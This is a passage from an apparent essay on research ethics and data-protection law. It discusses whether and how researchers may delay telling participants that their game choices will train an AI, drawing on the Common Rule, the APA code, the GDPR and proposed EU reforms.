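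Some people would certainly refuse. Treiman and colleagues report in *Opting In?* that most participants agreed to the training, but not that all did. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 12 people who influence AI indirectly and identified a type they call the "reluctant data contributor". They also cite Reddit moderators, who made more than 8,000 forums private to protest Reddit's new data relationships with AI companies. An earlier survey about hypothetical studies found that AI training did not make people less willing to take part on average, though a minority may still have felt strongly about it.

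The offer to withdraw has to reach that minority. Suppose 10 people in 100 would refuse if the researchers asked them first. If the offer afterward is a small link at the bottom of the page and only four of them use it, the AI will still learn from the other six. So the form should ask for a yes or a no, with neither preselected, and the researchers should leave anyone who doesn't answer out of the training data.

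Random assignment can help show whether the delay pressures people to agree. If 10% of the full-disclosure group refuse on this form but only 4% of the delayed group do, some people in the delayed group may be agreeing because they have already done the work. Similar rates would be reassuring but not conclusive. People in the full-disclosure group could choose with the AI in mind, so they may be more willing to let it learn from them. That would lower their refusal rate and hide some of the pressure on the delayed group.

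### Agreeing not to be told everything

Placebo researchers sometimes tell people that an inactive treatment is a painkiller. In *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (2005), Franklin Miller, David Wendler and Leora Swartzman defended "authorized deception", in which researchers tell participants before they consent that they will be misled about some aspect of the study and given an explanation afterward. Anyone who objects can then decline to take part. A study of AI training needs less than this, because the researchers only have to stay silent for a while and don't have to say anything false.

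People who know about the concealment may become suspicious. Martin and Katz (2010) tested this with experimentally induced pain and reported that including authorized deception in the consent process did not change the size of the placebo effect. This is encouraging, but a cream that may or may not relieve pain is very different from an undisclosed use of personal data. Someone who reads that researchers will explain "one use of your answers" later may well guess that it involves AI.

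Researchers could say less, such as that they will explain "some details of the study" at the end. This reveals less, but participants have also agreed to less, since they may assume the withheld details concern a hypothesis rather than an AI. It would be worth randomly assigning people to the two wordings and comparing their choices and their guesses about the study. If the more specific wording hardly changes either, there is no good reason to use the vaguer one.

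The wording also has to be true for everyone who reads it. In the protocol for parallel disclosure, the full-disclosure group signs the same consent form as the others and then learns about the AI before choosing. The researchers still don't tell this group that other people are reading different messages, and they should explain that at the end as well.

Participants' authorization justifies delaying the explanation but not the training itself, because agreeing to wait for an explanation doesn't mean agreeing to whatever it contains. Researchers also should not use authorization to hide something that many participants would find objectionable. For example, a person who would never help a company bargain harder with its customers may feel tricked into playing the game, even if the researchers delete the answers.

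### Is it unfair to tell people different things?

Even if both groups agreed to the concealment, one group gets to choose with more information. A participant in the delayed group could reasonably ask why someone else deserved to know first.

The value of the comparison and the small harm of waiting justify treating participants unequally. Giving everyone the same chance wouldn't justify it alone, because a lottery is usually a fair way to distribute something scarce, such as the last place in a shelter, and the researchers could easily give this information to everyone. Random assignment does prevent a different kind of unfairness, because it stops researchers from giving the vaguest message to the people they think least likely to complain.

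Telling everyone the same things by the end is a better answer, but only if nothing irreversible has happened in the meantime. People in the delayed group should be able to end up roughly where they would have been if they had known from the start. They can refuse to let their choices be used for training, and the researchers can let them choose again. Money is a minor issue in the ultimatum game, where uninformed people probably earn a few cents more because they accept more unfair offers. It would matter more in a game with high stakes, or if an AI had already used their choices to decide what strangers receive.

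Many people dislike randomized experiments even when they accept every option being compared. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Meyer, Heck and colleagues described policies to 5,873 people in 16 studies. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist and can print it on either their badges or a poster. People tended to find it appropriate to introduce either version everywhere, but less appropriate to randomly assign patients to the two versions to see which worked better. The pattern persisted even when people had no reason to prefer one policy, and when every option in the scenario involved unequal, random treatment.

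So an objection to randomized disclosure doesn't prove that the design is unfair. But the findings of Meyer and colleagues don't justify the design either, because they concern policies that people accept when each is judged separately, and many people may not accept delayed disclosure when it is judged that way. Researchers could find out by asking separate groups to judge three studies: one that tells everyone beforehand, one that tells everyone afterward, and one that chooses at random whom to tell beforehand. If people object to telling everyone afterward, they object to the concealment, and a fair lottery won't fix that.

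### Which designs need concealment?

The designs differ in how much they hide from people about their own choices.

| Design | What people may not know when they choose | What honesty requires |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized use | That an AI will learn from other participants | Keeping the uninformed group's choices out of the AI |
| Randomized probability | Whether they will be selected | A real lottery with the stated odds |
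| General disclosure | Which AI will learn from them, and whom it will affect | A full explanation and a choice before training |
| Delayed disclosure | That an AI will learn from them at all | Authorization, followed by a full explanation and a choice before training |
| Disclosure between blocks | During the first block, that an AI may learn from them | The same as for delayed disclosure, if the AI will use the first block |

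Randomized use and randomized probability are the easiest to defend because nobody has to choose without knowing how an AI will use their answers.

Randomized use loses this advantage if the researchers use the uninformed group to correct the data. Subtracting the awareness effect replaces the informed group's average with the uninformed group's, so the AI would learn an average determined by the people who heard nothing about it. If one of 100 uninformed people had demanded $1 more, that average would be one cent higher, but a higher demand from an informed person would not change it.

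Even if the uninformed group's answers never enter the training file, it would therefore be misleading to tell them that no AI will learn from them. The researchers should explain this use too, for example by saying "We will use your choices to adjust what an AI learns from other people." Saying so beforehand would make the group aware, so the researchers have to say it afterward and let people refuse, which is a form of delayed disclosure.

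The correction also needs its own permission, separate from those for training the AI and comparing the groups. Testing the AI needs this permission too if the researchers use the uninformed group's choices to decide which version to keep, but not if they only report how well a finished version predicts those choices, because that does not change the AI.

In all these cases, people need to be able to withdraw before the training starts. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue that people cannot meaningfully withdraw consent once a model has learned from their data. The data continue to influence the model, and retraining it may be too slow or expensive. Developers may also have built newer versions from the original model by then. The problem is smaller for a model that learns from only one person, since the researchers can delete it. But they still can't undo decisions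 the AI has already made about other people.

Delayed disclosure is defensible only if training starts after the withdrawal period ends. Giving participants an email address for complaints is not enough if training began an hour after the game. The researchers should also recalculate any correction if someone in the uninformed group withdraws.

Researchers who publish their data can promise not to train an AI on the uninformed group's choices, but they can't easily promise that nobody else will. Treiman and colleagues, for example, put the data from their 2023 experiments on the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers share their materials. This allows others to check the results, but it may also allow them to train an AI on those choices.

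### Were published studies truthful?

The Frankfurt experiment is a good model, because the algorithm really did learn from the students' choices and decide how much money people received.

The first ultimatum experiments are harder to judge. Treiman and colleagues mention an AI trained on participants' data, but do not describe how it worked or what it learned. They explain that the follow-up session was mainly meant to make people care about the AI, and they do not report the session's results or mention a debriefing. A reader therefore can't confirm that the message about training was true, though none of this shows that it was false.

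The same paper describes the human proposers as people from a separate experiment. Offers from $1 to $6 appeared equally often, whether they came from a person or an AI. The researchers could have achieved this by selecting from real offers, but a participant might wrongly conclude that people offer $1 as often as $5. The picture of a webcam could also have misled participants without any false statement, if some of them thought a camera was on.

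In the music experiment, the promise of recommendations appears to have been true, since Cen and colleagues write that the people who read it received personalized songs at the end. The messages about "likes" and listening time were true only if the algorithm behind the final recommendations treated the groups' behavior differently, and the description of the experiment doesn't make clear whether it did.

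Researchers can sometimes give participants different messages and make each one true by changing what happens. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, 899 people made decisions that affected either a person or a machine. Some learned that the machine's earnings would go to its programmer, others that they would go to another participant, and others that nobody would receive them. The researchers arranged the payments accordingly. But the programmer was one of the experimenters and kept the money for the research budget, so anyone who assumed the programmer would personally profit was mistaken.

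Some studies of people and AI contain plain falsehoods. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, participants read that their group had four human members and an AI assistant, although the other three "human" members were not really people taking part. Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, describes several more examples:

- In one study, researchers asked people to replace ingredients in a meal with the help of an AI that was right 75% of the time. They had written its suggestions themselves.
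- In another, people read that an AI was 85% accurate. This was true of the practice examples, which the researchers had chosen for that purpose, but the predictions that people later saw were right only 58.3% of the time.
- A third study told some people that an "algorithm" had produced an estimate. It had only averaged other people's guesses.

The researchers in the last example chose their wording to avoid deception, since averaging is technically an algorithm. Collins is not convinced, because most people would expect an algorithm to be more sophisticated than that. He also points out that language models have made it easier to put a working AI into an experiment. A small AI that learns to divide money has also become easier to include, so researchers who tell participants that their choices will train one have little excuse for not training it.

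## What do research rules and data-protection law allow?

American research rules can allow full, general and delayed disclosure if participants agree beforehand to learn some things later or an ethics board approves the omission. In the European Union, delayed disclosure is legally doubtful if researchers can link choices to a person, because researchers must explain the purpose when they collect the data. Companies that test notices on their own customers are mostly not covered by the research rules, but they must still follow privacy and consumer law.

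### Which studies do the American rules cover?

The main American regulation on research with human subjects is called the Common Rule because many federal agencies have adopted the same text. The current version, in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A psychologist with a federal grant has to follow it, but a company that pays for its own experiment usually does not. Many universities apply the same rules to all their studies, whoever pays. States can also add their own rules, as Maryland does by extending the federal ones to research without federal funding.

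The Common Rule also defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A music service that tests two notices on its customers solely to decide which one to keep isn't doing research in this sense, even if it assigns people at random.

Research rules can leave out even large experiments run by companies. In its best-known experiment, Facebook changed the emotional content of about 689,000 users' news feeds, and it published the results in 2014 with researchers from Cornell University. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the university's rules did not apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

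Data that has already been collected can also fall outside the rules. The Common Rule protects people whose information researchers obtain by interacting with them or in identifiable form. If one team publishes participants' choices without names, and nobody can readily work out who made them, another team can train an AI on those choices without asking anyone. A team that promises participants this won't happen therefore has to restrict access to the data.

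### The exemption for small games

The Common Rule exempts brief, harmless experiments with adults, which it calls "benign behavioral interventions". One of its examples is having people divide a nominal amount of cash between themselves and someone else, which is a dictator game.

Participants must agree beforehand to take part and to have their answers collected. The researchers must also either record the answers so that nobody can readily link them to a person, show that a leak would not harm participants' finances, jobs or reputations, or have an ethics board check their privacy protections.

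A study that deceives people about its nature or purposes loses the exemption unless they agreed beforehand to be "unaware of or misled" about them, so the wording of the consent form matters. "We will explain some details of the study at the end" may be too weak, because it does not mention purposes. "We will not tell you every purpose of this study until you have finished" is closer to the requirement and still doesn't mention AI.

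It is not clear from the regulation whether saying nothing about the training counts as deceiving people. Getting their agreement avoids the question.

The exemption also requires that the researchers have no reason to expect participants to find the intervention offensive or embarrassing. Dividing a dollar offends few people, but some might object to learning that they had trained an AI to bargain with customers. The researchers could argue that only the game counts as the intervention, but they would have a better case if they first ran a small pilot and asked people how they felt after the explanation.

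### When can an ethics board approve an omission?

Studies that don't qualify for an exemption, perhaps because the stakes are high or the participants are teenagers, need approval from an ethics board. The consent form normally has to explain the purposes of the research. According to eCFR, a board can approve a form that leaves this out if

- the risk is no greater than in daily life or routine tests
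- the researchers could not practicably do the study otherwise
- any identifiable data they use could not practicably be replaced by data without identities
- the omission does not harm participants' rights and welfare
- participants receive further relevant information afterward, whenever appropriate.

Northeastern University's *Waiver or alteration of informed consent* (2023) explains that the last condition is meant to require debriefing in studies that use deception.

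The second condition is harder to meet for researchers who only want to measure the awareness effect, because they could randomize the training use instead. For researchers who want an AI to learn from unaware choices, the fourth condition may be harder to meet than the second. Letting participants refuse before training starts would help them meet it.

Even a shortened consent form must include whatever a reasonable person would want to know before deciding whether to take part. A reasonable person might want to know about AI training even if they would take part anyway. If so, the board can't approve a form that omits it.

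A board may waive informed consent entirely under the same five conditions, and a waiver also removes the reasonable-person requirement. Read literally, the Common Rule could therefore allow a study without informed consent but forbid the same study with a partial consent form. Researchers with a waiver could still ask people whether they want to play and explain the training afterward.

Under the Common Rule, boards weighing a study's risks should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained in it. A board could therefore approve the training of an AI without asking how the AI would later treat people who need a place in a shelter. But if the AI will divide money between later participants in the same study, those participants are research subjects too, and the board has to consider the risks to them.

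### Does a general statement about future use help?

Researchers who collect identifiable private information must state in the consent form whether they might remove identifying details and then reuse or share the data in future research without asking participants again.

The first statement resembles general disclosure, but it covers only future studies. It doesn't explain that the present study will train an AI, and it doesn't mention commercial products.

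The Common Rule also allows *broad consent*, in which people agree that their identifiable data may be stored and reused in later research. Researchers must give them a general description that would lead a reasonable person to expect the kind of research that follows. Researchers must also tell people that they may not hear about particular studies, including some they might have refused. A description such as "research and the development of technology" is probably too vague to lead people to expect an AI that allocates shelter places.

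Broad consent applies only to the reuse of data collected for something else, so it cannot replace ordinary consent in the study that first records the choices. If researchers ask someone for broad consent and that person refuses, a board cannot later waive consent for storing or reusing their identifiable data in research.

### The psychologists' code

Members of the American Psychological Association must also follow its ethics code, whoever funds their work. Standard 8.07 allows deception only in important studies that cannot be done without it, and forbids psychologists to deceive people about research that is expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

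Under the same standard, the explanation should preferably come when each person finishes, and must come no later than the end of data collection. In a study that runs from Monday to Friday, the researchers could wait until Friday evening to explain the AI to everyone, so that participants don't tell each other about it, but they could not wait another month to see whether the AI works.

Standard 8.08 covers debriefing, including in studies without deception. Psychologists must promptly offer participants information about the study and try to correct any misconceptions they know participants have. If they delay or withhold this information for scientific or humane reasons, they must take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of harm.

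### Europe's duty to explain the purpose

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies as well as universities. Under Article 13, anyone who collects personal data directly from people must tell them at that time what the data are for. The main exception is for information that people already have.

This is a serious problem for delayed disclosure. If the researchers already plan to train an AI when they record the first choice, training is one of the purposes of recording it. Telling participants ten minutes later is probably too late, even if they can all then refuse.

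Article 13 allows an organization to adopt a new purpose later, provided that it informs people before using their data for that purpose. Training is not a new purpose in this case, because the researchers designed the study around it. They could argue that they collect the choices only to compare the groups, and that training becomes a purpose only when a participant agrees to it, but this argument would be stronger if they had not yet decided whether to train an AI.

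Article 14 is more flexible, but it applies only to data not collected from the person concerned. It allows researchers not to inform people individually if doing so would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research. A team that obtains identifiable choices from another university might qualify, but the team that ran the game would not, because it collected the choices directly from the participants.

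General disclosure does not solve the problem either. European data-protection authorities, in their guidelines on transparency, give "We may use your personal data for research purposes" as an example of poor practice because it is unclear what kind of research this means. They criticize a sentence about developing new services for the same reason. The sample wording for general disclosure, "We may use your answers in research and in the development of technology", is unclear about both the research and the technology.

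Recital 33, part of the GDPR's introductory text, allows people to consent to an area of scientific research when researchers cannot yet identify the exact purpose. A description such as "research on how AI systems should divide resources" might be specific enough, but it would reveal that the study concerns AI. The recital is also poorly suited to studies where the researchers already know what they will do.

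Pistilli and Trevelin explain that under GDPR, people must consent to each purpose separately. If researchers rely on consent, they would therefore have to ask separately about training the AI, comparing the groups and correcting the data. They may have another legal basis, such as a university's public task, but they still have to explain the purpose.

The simplest way for the researchers to avoid the GDPR is to record only the choices, in a form that nobody can reasonably link to a person. The duty to inform then does not apply. But withdrawal becomes harder, because the researchers no longer know whose choices to delete. They could give each participant a random code and keep no list of who has which code. A participant could then withdraw by sending back the code. Recruitment websites complicate this, because their account numbers may allow someone to identify the participants.

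### Would the proposed reform allow delayed disclosure?

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on 19 November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposals include a definition of scientific research and lighter duties to inform people, according to Muldowney and O'Hara's *Insights From The EU Digital Omnibus Package*.

The new exception might be quite limited. A June 2026 draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) covers *further processing*, in which the organization that collected the data later uses it for another purpose. If that purpose is scientific research, and informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, the organization could publish information about the new use instead of contacting everyone.

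The draft's main example is an organization that did not expect to do research when it collected the data and no longer has people's contact details. Researchers who use delayed disclosure, by contrast, plan the training from the start and can still reach their participants on screen.

The drafting also deals with research that would be seriously impaired if people were informed. That provision would suit delayed disclosure better, because telling participants earlier would make them aware of the use. But if the exception covers only further processing, it would not apply to a use planned from the beginning.

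Another proposed exception also looks unhelpful. Mondaq's *EU Omnibus* describes the Commission's version, which would remove the duty to inform in simple relationships where people can reasonably be assumed to have the information already. The Council of the EU gives the example of a craftsman and their clients. Participants in an uninformed group, by design, do not know about the AI training.

The proposals could still affect which data the GDPR covers. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the Council would keep the current definition of personal data and clarify when people are identifiable. But the privacy group noyb expects the changes to put many user numbers and other pseudonyms outside the GDPR, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. If noyb is right, researchers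 who see only account numbers might no longer have to inform participants.

None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that negotiations would begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* reports that members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. The Council had already adopted the package's separate changes to AI rules on 29 June 2026.

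### Can people take their choices back out of an AI?

Under the GDPR, people who consented to the use of their data can withdraw that consent at any time and may ask an organization to erase the data. But withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful, and researchers can sometimes refuse erasure if it would seriously impair their research. A participant who withdraws after training may therefore have a clear right to stop further use of their original choices, but a less certain right to have the model changed.

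How fully erasure can remove a person's influence depends on the model. Suppose an AI offers the average minimum of 200 people, which is $2.50. If someone whose minimum was $4 withdraws, the researchers can subtract that answer and divide by 199. The new average is about $2.49, the same as if that person had never taken part.

Researchers can't remove a person's data from a trained neural network by subtracting a single number. They can reduce the retraining needed by splitting the participants into ten groups, training a separate model on each and combining the models' predictions. If one person withdraws, only one model needs retraining. But five withdrawals will affect about four models on average, so the benefit shrinks quickly as more people withdraw.

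Removal is even harder once other organizations have copied or adapted a model. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that companies using a model often have no access to its original training data, so they may be unable to find out whose data it contains.

The Council of the EU proposes a compromise for sensitive data, such as health information, that ends up in a model unintentionally. Developers would have to remove the data when they find it. If removal were impossible or took disproportionate effort, they would have to stop the model from revealing the data or using it to produce outputs. This could work for a model that has memorized someone's illness, but it would do little for a person who no longer wants an AI to learn from their generosity, because their generosity affects the model's general behavior and there may be no particular output to block.

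In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built with its users' photos, after accusing it of misleading them. A company that misleads users when collecting their choices could therefore have to delete its models as well as the data.

### Could a company randomize its notices?

AI companies often train on conversations unless users object. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues examined six large American developers' policies and found that all six appeared to train on chats by default. Anthropic had previously not trained on most consumer chats, but in August 2025 it asked users to choose whether to allow it. In the notice to existing users, the switch was already set to allow training.

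Such defaults make randomized tests tempting because a company could show different notices to millions of people at little cost. It could lawfully test two clear and accurate notices. If more people read one than the other, the company could estimate the effect of reading without hiding the training from anyone.

In Europe, both versions would have to satisfy Article 13 and be easy to find and understand. The company could not make one obscure to create an unaware group. If it relied on consent, it also could not test a switch already set to "yes", because consent requires a clear action by the user.

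The Council's October position might remove the need for consent in many cases. According to The Paypers, noyb reads it as presuming that companies that train AI have a "legitimate interest" in using personal data. People could still object in some cases. This change alone would not allow delayed disclosure, because permission to use data without consent does not include permission to use it without telling people.

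Users may also find it harder to discover which group they were in. According to a study for the European Trade Union Institute, described in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, the reform could let employers refuse some requests for personal data. Uber drivers used such requests under the existing law to obtain information about automated decisions. A worker who suspected their choices were training an AI might want to do the same.

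American companies have more freedom, within limits. In February 2024, FTC staff warned that it could be unfair or deceptive for a company to start using customers' data for AI training and announce this only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. Hiding the change from a random half of customers would not make it fairer. California also requires larger businesses to tell people why they are collecting personal information at or before the time they collect it, so delayed disclosure is risky for any company with customers there.

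A company can avoid most of these problems by randomizing the training use, but it would still need to tell the uninformed group accurately how it uses their data, including for any comparison or correction.

### How the rules apply to each disclosure

The table applies to low-risk studies in which training is planned from the start and the data can be linked to participants. The first column covers studies under the Common Rule.

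| | University research in the US | Research in the EU | Company product tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Allowed, and often exempt for small games with adults | Allowed with a legal basis and the other information that Article 13 requires | Allowed if the notice is accurate; companies can randomize its wording and layout |
| General disclosure | Possible if participants agree beforehand not to know every purpose, or if a board approves the omission | Probably too vague | Probably too vague in the EU; risky in the US if it misleads people or omits a purpose that state law requires |
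| Delayed disclosure | Possible on the same conditions, with an explanation afterward | Doubtful now, and probably still doubtful under the proposed reform | Probably unlawful in the EU; outside the Common Rule in most US cases, but risky under consumer and state privacy law |
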